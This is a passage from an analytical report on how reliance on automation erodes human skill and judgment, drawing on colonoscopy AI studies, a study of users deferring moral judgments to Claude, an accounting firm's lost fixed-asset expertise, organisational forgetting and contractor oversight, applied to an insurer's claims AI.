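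In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen while the doctor works. The centres used it on only some days, as part of a separate trial, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

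Before they began using AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Doctors also need manual skill to steer the camera to the far end of the bowel. They failed to get there in four of the earlier examinations and eight of the later ones. A few extra failures can't explain the fall in detection, because at the old rate the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. They were still reaching the right places but recognising less of what was there, so they resemble the pilots who flew well but misread their situation more than people who have forgotten how to fly.

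Noticing adenomas also takes some manual work, because a doctor has to look behind the folds of the bowel while withdrawing the camera. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent doing this. A doctor who hurried would miss adenomas without having become worse at recognising them.

The detection rate also can't distinguish lower sensitivity from a higher decision criterion, because it counts only growths that turned out to be adenomas. It would help to know how many harmless growths the doctors removed. If that number also fell, they had probably become more reluctant to act or were looking less carefully.

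Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on, as if waiting for its marks. If the Polish doctors kept that habit on days without AI, they may have searched less without losing any of their knowledge of what an adenoma looks like.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favorable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who leave the searching to AI may turn their attention to other tasks, such as judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

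### Other explanations for the fall

All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, and the study included no centre without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. In January 2022, for example, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that tired or hurried doctors could explain the lower rate.

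The patients also differed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so a drop of five percentage points in the older group's share would have lowered the expected detection rate by about one point. The larger share of men would have raised it by about half a point. These differences are too small to explain a fall of six points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, and patients from a waiting list may differ in ways nobody recorded.

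The results from days with AI are also puzzling, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, no better than before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight points. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same and the AI had worked that well, the rate would have been around 36%. Perhaps the AI was less useful in ordinary practice, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been searching less well on all days, with the AI partly making up for it when they used it.

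Critics have also pointed to the study's other measures. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The change in the average is weak support for them, because it fell by about a fifth, as the detection rate did, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The result for advanced adenomas is a better objection, since missing only small growths would harm patients less. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the results are compatible with a rise or fall of about half.

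Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied to letters about their study by describing it as hypothesis-generating and asking for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). In it, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

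| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is narrow enough that a lasting fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely.

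Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI completely. A habit of waiting for the AI's marks would explain that better than forgotten knowledge would. This would be little help to an insurer that has no plans to stop using its system.

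The difference may have other causes. AI did not improve the experienced Norwegians' results, and some may have ignored it, in which case they would not have come to depend on it. The study also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it could not detect a decline in finding them.

The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed doctors for three years at a hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. The doctors worked in both kinds of room. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. This counts against the idea that alternating between working with and without AI is enough to lower that rate. But three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), notes that the team included developers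 of the AI system. The editorial also mistakenly attributes the fall in the Polish study especially to less experienced doctors, although that study included no such doctors.

In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers told their critics that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in length, participants and methods to support firm conclusions. Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) likewise concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

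Experienced people may become worse at noticing things within three months of getting AI, but the main evidence is one study with no comparison group, and two later studies did not find this decline. All of these doctors also kept doing the whole examination themselves, while the insurer's staff no longer settle claims and would get far less practice. Whether a growth is an adenoma is also a question of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's aims.

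### Conversations that hand over value judgments

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest observation of people handing over judgments about values. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic.

The researchers studied what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. For value judgments, they graded how far the user had handed moral questions to the AI.

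| Grade | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps users work out what they themselves value |
| Mild | Users occasionally ask what the AI thinks but keep the decision |
| Moderate | Users regularly let the AI decide what is right or wrong |
| Severe | Users systematically leave moral judgment to the AI |

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one graded the rest. Over 95% of the second model's grades were within one level of those given by human graders. This is a loose test because the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" counts as a match for "severe".

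Severe cases were rare, and for value judgments they made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds of harm together occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users who handed over value judgments mostly wanted a verdict on someone they knew or on whether they themselves had behaved badly, and they rarely argued with the answer.

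These rates describe conversations, not people. The researchers looked at single transcripts, so they could not tell whether many users do this once or a few do it every day. For the same reason, they could not tell whether someone who keeps asking "am I wrong?" becomes less able to answer the question alone.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had already happened, such as expressions of regret. They found signs of harm involving actions in 0.018% of conversations. Some people, for example, had sent a message the AI wrote for them and then felt it wasn't really theirs. They found no cases involving value judgments. But they point out that this method detects only people who recognise the harm and mention it in the same conversation. It would miss people whose values had shifted to match the AI's, because they would see nothing to regret.

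In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings could reflect a weakness of short-term preferences or a real wish to defer. In either case, an insurer could not treat its handlers' satisfaction with an assistant as a sign that they were still judging for themselves, because they might be happiest with one that took over their hardest files.

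Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave ability out of their definition of disempowerment. Under this definition, someone can be disempowered without losing any capacity, and losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Someone with satellite navigation loses nothing important by forgetting how to steer by the stars. But the owners of an insurer would be disempowered if they could no longer tell which refusals they objected to.

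### Surveys of confidence, effort and fear

Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether judgment fades. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveying students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Respondents worked on four maths problems of increasing difficulty and, if they used ChatGPT, said whether they thought its answer was correct and whether they could prove it.

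By the third survey, 96% of respondents used AI every day, up from 52%. They remained confident that the AI's answers were right, but on the harder problems they became less confident that they could prove it. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the difficult part of working with AI is now checking solutions rather than finding them.

The surveys are too small to support strong conclusions. They had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and some people dropped out or joined between surveys. In a group of 23, three people answering differently can lower a figure from 100% to 87%. The researchers ran no statistical tests and had no comparison group. Their accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. They report that 95.2%, 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8% of answers to the four problems were correct. The first three percentages are possible with 21 respondents but not with 23, and the last with 23 but not with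 21. The figures may therefore combine different surveys or leave out people who skipped a question.

Lower confidence might be a good sign, because someone who has learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes they can't spot is right to be less sure of catching them. To measure how well people check ChatGPT's answers, the researchers would have had to give them wrong answers and count how many they caught.

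In a larger survey in 2025, Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, people who had more confidence in the AI did less critical thinking. Their ability to think critically may have been starting to decline, or they may only have been saving effort, like the recruiters with the better AI. The survey cannot establish which, because it did not test how well people could think if they had to.

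*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared that relying too much on AI would make them lose skills. The article does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. These fears may depend as much on what respondents had read as on what they had noticed at work. The Polish study, for example, had been widely reported the year before.

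### Losses that people don't notice

The Polish results show why someone might not notice such a loss. In the later period, the doctors did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI, so a fall of six percentage points means they found adenomas in about two fewer patients per doctor over three months. Nobody could notice that difference, especially since a bowel with a missed adenoma looks healthy to the doctor. Budzyń and Romańczyk, who both work at one of the four centres, told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

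Some airline pilots overrated their hand-flying, and people who worked with a biased AI also misjudged themselves. At an accounting firm that had automated part of its work, neither the staff nor their managers noticed that the staff were losing skills.

People can also wrongly believe that their abilities have declined. An office worker surnamed Choi told Korea JoongAng Daily that using AI out of habit sometimes felt like losing the ability to find problems and handle work alone. Choi may be right, or may have lost only confidence. Such a feeling is a reason to test someone's abilities, but it isn't enough to show a decline.

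Self-reports are weakest when claims handlers' standards have changed, because handlers can only answer by the standards they have now. Surveys could still collect useful facts about what handlers do, such as how many files they open and when they last overruled the system, though the insurer's records would be more reliable.

Surveys can also measure the loss of takeover skill, the ability to do the work without AI, instead of the loss of judgment. Another worker in the same article, surnamed Kim, has an AI grade reports and revises them until they score at least 95. When a report passes the first time, Kim is sometimes as happy as if the boss had praised it, but also worries about being unable to write a good report without AI. Kim has also let the AI decide what counts as a good report, and did not mention whether the boss would agree with the scores.

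## Case study of an accounting firm that automated its fixed-asset work

Kim could find out whether the worry about writing reports alone is justified by trying to write one without AI. An accounting firm in northern Europe unintentionally ran a similar test in 2015, when its managers withdrew software that had done its fixed-asset accounting for seven years. Its accountants, some of them very experienced, found that they could no longer do the work.

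*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what happened from 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020. Thirteen worked at the firm, two at the company that made the software and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers had set out to ask about automation in general and learned of the lost skills by chance, when three accountants said they were struggling.

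By then the software had been gone for about a year, so most of the evidence about earlier years comes from memory. The researchers did not test anyone's skills, and only four of the people they interviewed had been affected first-hand. But those four gave similar accounts, and clients complained about the errors that followed.

### Seven years with the software

Fixed assets are things a company owns and uses for years, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of each one over several years, a practice called depreciation. In this firm's country, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax, and someone has to track the difference.

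Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000, writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts and claims 25% of the remaining value each year for tax. The tax claim is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second, so after two years the client has claimed €23,750 more for tax than it has written off in its accounts. If nobody records such differences for several years, across all of a client's assets, the source of a mismatch becomes very hard to find. The law contains little practical guidance, so accountants learn this work mostly by doing it.

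The firm, which has nearly 1,000 employees, did this work for clients that included energy companies with complex assets. From 2008, its accountants only had to enter what each asset cost and choose a depreciation method. The software did the calculations, kept up with changes in the law and filled in a report laid out like the tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. It followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, as Rinta-Kahila (2024) points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*

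In 2015 the managers dropped the specialised software because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole company. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that they expected the fixed-asset accountants to manage without it. The accountants told them which features the new system should have, but left out an important one, allocating the differences between the accounts and the tax reports, because they did not know the old software had been doing it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) quotes an accountant who recalled people discussing a "luxury feature" and deciding to leave it out, without realising that it was this one.

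After that, nobody made the allocations. The two papers differ on how long this lasted. In the 2023 paper, clients and the tax agency started asking about mismatched balance sheets some months after the change. In the 2018 paper, an accountant says a year passed before anyone noticed, and two years of allocations were missing. The firm had to call in the software's makers to trace the missing amounts and produce correct tax reports.

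### What the accountants stopped doing

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe three things that weakened while the firm used the software. The first was the accountants' awareness of what was being done. The software could show how it had reached any figure, but the accountants rarely looked. Sue (all names are invented), who had been at the firm for 15 years when the interviews began, said users could relax because they did not really have to check whether they were doing the work correctly.

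The accountants also stopped keeping their knowledge up to date. The firm had made one of them the software's "key user", who went to outside training and taught the others. Amy often tuned out during these internal sessions, since the software would account for any new rule anyway. Yet she and a colleague, Mary, were legally responsible for the fixed-asset records of many clients.

Third, their assessment of the results weakened. One accountant had checked the software's reports at "an approximate level only" and mostly trusted them. When problems appeared later, this accountant could not diagnose them and wondered whether the superficial checking was to blame. When the tax agency asked Mary about an unclear item, she pasted the software's suggested answer into her reply.

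The accountant's explanation is plausible, but it is a guess made in hindsight. Rough checking may have eroded the accountant's ability to diagnose problems, or the accountant may have checked roughly because they already understood too little to do more.

Forgetting explained only some of the missing skill. The 2018 paper compares an accountant who had known how to do the work by hand but forgot with one who never learned because they had not done it before the software arrived. Bainbridge had predicted both problems for plant operators.

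When the firm did this work manually, before 2008, its reports often contained errors, and dealing with the tax authorities about them was a routine part of the job. Some of the mistakes made after 2015 might therefore have happened with manual work too. The missing allocations are harder to explain this way, because Amy said the accountants had not known that this step was necessary.

This omission is also the best evidence that the ability to check had faded. The accountants, now preparing the reports largely by hand, sent them out without noticing that a step was missing. In signal detection terms, this looks more like low sensitivity than a high decision criterion, because they had little reason to let their own errors through. But the study can't show whether they would have caught a software error, since they said the software made none.

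### The feedback loop

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss by adapting a pattern from management theory called "shifting the burden", in which people relieve a symptom with a quick fix that makes them less able to deal with the cause. For example, someone who drinks coffee to get through the day may put off sleeping properly, and then need more coffee.

At the accounting firm, the loop ran like this:

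1. Fixed-asset work is difficult and tedious, so the accountants rely on the software.
2. The software does the work well, and they become complacent, assuming that all is well without checking.
3. They pay less attention to the steps, the rules and the reports.
4. Their skill declines.
5. The work would now be even harder to do by hand, so they have more reason to rely on the software.

The managers became complacent too, because the software saved time and so improved the firm's performance. They saw no need to enforce training or check anyone's skills, which made the accountants even less attentive. The firm encouraged most of its accountants to attend outside training but didn't require it, and it never assessed their fixed-asset skills. Most of the firm's remaining expertise therefore belonged to the key user, who disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

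The accountants and managers both missed the decline because all the signs they relied on were good. The accountants no longer got the frequent questions from the tax office that used to reveal their misunderstandings, and the managers saw time savings. Even the explanation feature may have made things worse, because the accountants felt reassured that they could look up the reasoning if they needed it.

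The last step of the first loop has the least evidence. The accountants seem to have trusted the software heavily because it was reliable, and nobody showed that their reliance grew because they were losing skill. The best support for this step comes from after the software was withdrawn, when the accountants found the manual work excruciating and pleaded to have the automation back. The managers refused because they thought the accountants should have these skills themselves. The diagram of the loop also shows only the direction of each effect. Sue might have lost most of her skill in the first two years or the last two, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say when she lost it.

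The researchers later presented the model to four people at two other accounting companies, who recognised the problem and found the explanation convincing. Their response suggests that people in the trade find the loop plausible, but it doesn't show that the loop operated in those companies.

### Losing skill without complacency

A firm could also deliberately let these skills decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organisation that knows its staff will lose skill without practice and weighs the cost of practice against the harm from errors. In the model, an automated checker helps people find errors but is occasionally unavailable. The better the checker, the less human skill adds while it is working, so the organisation has staff practise less. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

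| Quality of the checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are illustrative. People with no training for the task would catch 12.6% of errors, so staff who use the best checker are not much better than untrained people when the checker fails. The organisation still does better on average, because failures are uncommon and it starts retraining staff at once.

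The accounting firm's software did the work instead of checking it, but the incentive was similar. According to Rinta-Kahila, the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks the team became complacent without noticing. He may be right that seven years of accurate reports were worth a difficult recovery. But unlike the organisation in the model, which chooses to run that risk, the accounting firm did not know it was running one.

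### How the accountants recovered

The accountants could still open the old software's records for long-standing clients. They copied its finished tax forms into Excel, tried to work out how it had calculated each figure, and compared its results with their own calculations. They also studied the law and the software's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the tax rules. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to Chamber of Commerce courses. This time, the managers made attendance compulsory.

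By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not say that the skills had fully recovered, and part of those two years passed before anyone knew there was a problem.

In the accounting manager's view, rebuilding the calculations by hand brought back the accountants' ability to verify figures as well as their ability to do the work. One accountant found it "painstaking" to verify the tax figures in Excel, but said it made the whole process clear and reduced the need to rely on the software's ready-made statements. Mary no longer had to keep consulting the instructions. The manager said in the 2018 paper that people who have lost their know-how will not become alarmed and ask whether a number makes sense, and that the ability to question numbers in this way had been growing again.

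The accountants' method depended on old results they could trust. Claims handlers who tried to relearn their job from an AI's past refusals might also learn the drift in its decisions. They would need cases that the owners had decided, or that people had settled before the AI was in use.

### If the software had stayed

In one office, people seem to have become worse at checking work as they became worse at doing it. But the loss came to light because the managers withdrew the software and the accountants had to work without it. If an AI slowly departed from its owners' standards, they might never withdraw it, and a similar loss could go unnoticed.

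The accounting firm also had outsiders who could recognise its mistakes. The tax agency knows the tax rules, and a client can see when the figures on a balance sheet do not match. But a customer who receives the insurer's letter about the rotted kitchen floor does not know what the insurer's owners would have wanted. Tax law also needs interpretation, but nobody at the accounting firm disputed that its reports should comply with the law. The study therefore offers evidence about verification competence and takeover skill, but very little about evaluative judgment of intent.

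In their last round of interviews, the researchers asked staff whether the lost skills would have become a problem if the software had stayed in use indefinitely. Penttinen, one of the researchers, later told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating…*, that the system had been "too perfect" in a way, and that full automation causes no problems as long as it works. In his view, something has to happen to reveal the loss.

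Carol, who ran the accounting centre and knew fixed-asset work well, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant replied that they came from the software's report. A manager could ask this on any working day without switching off the software, but would need to know enough about the work to see that the answer was unsatisfactory.

Researchers can also test people without their software while their employer goes on using it. Dowling, Leech and Moroney did this in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (2008), with auditors from three large international firms whose systems gave different amounts of help. The auditors had to list the main business risks for clients in an industry they knew, without using their systems. Those who normally used a system that gave little help listed more of the relevant risks. The firms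 may have differed in whom they hired or how they trained them, so the software may not have caused the gap. But the test found a difference in knowledge that the auditors' everyday work might have hidden.

Similar signs appeared at a hospital system while it was still using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer patients. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed staff there for a year. Planning became 15% faster during that time, and one administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good. But specialists said in interviews that their intuition was "rusting", and when a couple of planners made a plan without the AI as an informal exercise, it took them longer than it used to.

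The firm could have tested its accountants more specifically by giving them a tax report without the depreciation differences and asking whether it was ready to send. They would probably have approved it, since they later sent out reports with the same fault. But whoever set the test would have had to know about the missing step, and by 2015 perhaps only the key user and a few managers did.

The insurer could ask its handlers why the owners would refuse the claim for the kitchen floor. If a handler answered that the system had refused it, the problem would be as obvious as it was to Carol. But a handler who had read several hundred of the AI's letters might give a fluent reason, and only someone who knew what the owners wanted could tell whether that was the owners' reason.

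## Institutional memory in organisations that lose staff or contract work out

Institutional memory is the knowledge of how and why an organisation does things, held in its people, records and routines. One employee at the accounting firm held most of its remaining knowledge of fixed-asset work, and then left. Other organisations spread what they know more widely. The insurer might still be able to check its AI's refusals after its claims staff had stopped deciding claims, if enough institutional memory survived in its records, routines or other employees.

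### Where an organisation keeps what it knows

In 1991 the management researchers James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson described an organisation's memory as spread over several "storage bins", an image that many later studies have used. The bins include individual people, the routines for getting work done and the structure of roles. Adding written records gives four places to look for the insurer's memory.

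| Place | How to settle a claim | Why the insurer settles it that way |
|---|---|---|
| People | Handlers can put a price on a rotted floor | Some of them remember what the owners objected to in past cases |
| Records | Policy wording, past payments | Minutes or memos, if somebody wrote the reason down |
| Routines | A plumber inspects every large leak | Often nothing, since people can follow a routine without knowing the reason for it |
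| Structures | Large claims go to a senior handler | A second person must agree before the company refuses a doubtful claim |

The right-hand column is much easier to lose. Suppose a floor rotted behind a customer's fitted dishwasher ten years ago. The leak was old, but the company's owners agreed to pay because nobody could have seen it. The file shows an amount and a date. A handler who was there also remembers that the payment was an exception, and why it was made. Once that handler retires, someone reading the file could just as easily conclude that the company had paid by mistake.

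Remembering how to do a task is therefore different from remembering what it was for and which exceptions people agreed on, and researchers have mostly measured memory of how to do it.

### How fast shipyards and aircraft makers forgot

Economists usually look for organisational forgetting in production costs. Builders need fewer hours per ship as they gain experience, which economists often write as

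hours per ship = a × K^(−b)

Here *K* is the yard's accumulated experience, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how quickly experience saves time. If yards never forgot, *K* would simply be the number of ships built so far. To allow for forgetting, researchers let experience shrink by a fraction *δ* each month:

next month's K = (1 − δ) × this month's K + ships built this month

They then find the *δ* that best fits the recorded hours.

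The best-known estimates of how fast organisations lose knowledge come from the American yards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. The blogger kingcnut quotes César Hidalgo's account of them in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards' knowledge decayed by about 15% to 25% a month. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) used primary sources from the National Archives to account for differences in what the yards were building, and found much lower rates, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's figure at 3% to 6% a month.

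A monthly rate may be less alarming than it sounds. The table shows a yard that stands idle for a year, assuming that each doubling of experience cuts the hours per ship by 20% (*b* is about 0.32).

| Experience lost per month | Experience left after a year | Extra hours for the next ship |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 137% |
| 5% | 54% | 22% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

At 5% a month, the yard loses nearly half its experience, but its next ship takes only about a fifth more work.

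Nobody can observe *K* directly, so anything else that raises the hours can look like forgetting. This is also the main objection to the aircraft evidence. C. Lanier Benkard's influential 2000 study found substantial forgetting in Lockheed's aircraft production. Morris Kleiner and two economists who had worked on costs at McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, disputed that conclusion, as Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem?* They added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to the model (airlines with grounded planes may demand parts from unfinished ones). Forgetting then explained much less of the change in costs. Their case is weaker for Lockheed's L-1011 than for McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a stand-in.

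They also compared costs before and after strikes, during which supervisors and managers took the assembly workers' places on the line. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal. Clement reports that they took this to mean that individual workers got rusty while the organisation as a whole forgot very little. A strike is too short to test memory over several years. Still, the result is encouraging for an insurer that keeps even a few people settling claims, since a small group may be able to preserve the knowledge for everyone else.

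All these studies measure how efficiently an organisation makes something, which is closer to takeover skill than to judgment. Workers at a yard that needed a fifth more hours might still have known just as well what made a ship seaworthy. The yard's customer, the US government, also had its own view of what the ships should be.

### Weapons knowledge that documents did not preserve

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi studied nuclear weapons to learn what written records leave out. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises their research, which they published in 1995. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet designers set out simply to copy it, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.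 Britain also tried to copy the bomb. Although several British scientists had worked on the original, the British also took longer than the Americans, and their design came out significantly different.

MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this to tacit knowledge, which people have not put into words and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, so it can be lost if nobody practises it and no new generation learns it. They don't treat the copied bombs as conclusive evidence, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The British delay doesn't fit a simple version of the argument well, because Britain had experienced people as well as documents. Those people may have known only parts of the work,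 or the delay may have had more to do with industry than with knowledge.

The longer version, which MacKenzie (1996) reprints in *Knowing Machines*, also draws on interviews with nearly 50 current or retired members of weapons laboratories. By then the laboratories had written much of their knowledge into computer programs that simulate explosions, some up to a million lines long. The designers insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgment. They had an obvious interest in believing this, but they could also test their judgment by setting off a bomb. Many were uneasy about a future without tests, in which they would have to rely more on simulations. MacKenzie and Spinardi counted no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers in the United States, and the number was falling fast as people retired or left.

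A lost skill may also come back in a different form. Some archaeologists have taught themselves to shape flint using Stone Age methods, but MacKenzie points out that it is hard to know whether they recovered the old skill or created a new one. An insurer that tried to rebuild a lost sense of fairness would have the same difficulty. New handlers could learn to decide doubtful claims confidently and consistently while following a standard the owners never held. Owners who were still around could correct them, but nobody could once everyone who had agreed to pay for the floor behind the dishwasher had left.

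### Buying work and judging it

Contracting out provides the longest record of people handing over work they must still judge. The US government has relied on contractors since George Washington's day, as the political scientist Donald Kettl told a congressional subcommittee. In *Contracting Fairness*, Kettl (2016) argued that a government has to be a "smart buyer" that specifies clearly what it wants, chooses good suppliers and checks that it gets what it paid for. His earlier book *Sharing Power* (1993) found that government was often a poor judge of what it bought, and that the problems grew as markets became less competitive.

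One of Kettl's examples is the company that did background checks for the Office of Personnel Management, which handles US government staffing. Part of its pay depended on how many security clearances it approved. Investigators later found that it had long certified unfinished checks as complete. Someone who knew what a finished check contains could have discovered this by opening enough files, without any subtle understanding of the government's aims. A refusal that contains no errors but that the owners would have hated is much harder to catch.

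Kettl also warned that an agency's capacity could erode if it relied too heavily on contractors for its long-term missions, but his figures don't test this directly. He found problems with managing contracts in half of the 32 areas of government that Congress's audit office considered most prone to waste and fraud. He gave no matching count for areas that were not on the list, and an agency with problems may have managed contracts badly from the start. The 24 areas that left the list over 25 years are more informative. He judged that better contract management was essential in half of those cases, so an organisation can apparently get better at overseeing work without taking the work back.

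Kelman, in *Remaking Federal Procurement*, is less worried about losing hands-on skill. He argues that a government "need not know how to produce the products or services" it buys. It needs to set its requirements and the supplier's incentives, choose the supplier and manage the contract, and these skills differ from those needed to make computers or run schools. This works well for a computer, because a buyer who could never build one can still see that it runs too slowly. It works less well when the buyer needs expertise to notice a problem, as with many refused claims.

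### Britain's intelligent customer

A nuclear power station can also run for years on a flawed safety analysis, so Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects every company with a nuclear site licence to be an "intelligent customer" for work it commissions. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, defines this as the ability to understand when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise it, and evaluate and accept the result.

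The guide gives the example of a safety case, the reasoned argument that a plant is safe. A company may hire contractors to write one. Its own staff must then know enough to understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it and take the lead in presenting the argument to the regulator. But ONR accepts that they may not know enough to do the detailed analysis themselves. This is close to Collins and Evans's view that a person can judge a practice without being able to perform it.

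ONR expects companies to consider how their safety capability might degrade over time, especially if they contract out major parts of their technical work. It also expects them to identify the posts that carry intelligent customer duties, plan for the loss of anyone who is the only person with a skill and, on construction projects, formally hand over the duties when someone new takes the post. ONR recognises that an established company may have increased its use of contractors without a coherent policy. Value drift could begin in a similar way, through many small arrangements that nobody considered together.

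Inspectors are supposed to check whether staff can explain how they arrived at the specification, why they chose the contractor and how they decided that the result was good enough. Carol asked a similar question at the accounting firm.

The "design authority" is the part of the scheme that comes closest to preserving knowledge of what the work was for. It is the group inside the company responsible for knowing the overall basis for a plant's safety. If outside designers hold the detailed knowledge of the plant's systems, ONR expects the design authority to act as an intelligent customer towards them. An insurer's equivalent would be a few people responsible for knowing why each claims rule exists and when the owners had set it aside.

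ONR says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to several accidents and failures, including problems in building nuclear plants at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, and the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. These cases are a good reason to take oversight seriously. But the guide sets out expectations without comparing companies that meet them with companies that don't, so it can't show how much an intelligent customer improves safety.

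### NASA and the loss of *Columbia*

NASA had a great deal of expertise, and contractors did much of the work on its space shuttles. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew, after foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing. The investigators wrote in a synopsis carried by Spaceflight Now that the programme's management practices were as much a cause as the foam. Warwick reported in the aviation publication Flight International that their chairman, Hal Gehman, described the organisational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances".

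A system of checks preserves an organisation's memory in the roles it gives people. Someone has to ask a question even when nobody present remembers the accident that first made it seem necessary. If an insurer dropped its rule that a second person must agree to every doubtful refusal of a claim, each claims handler might know as much as before, but the insurer would catch fewer mistakes.

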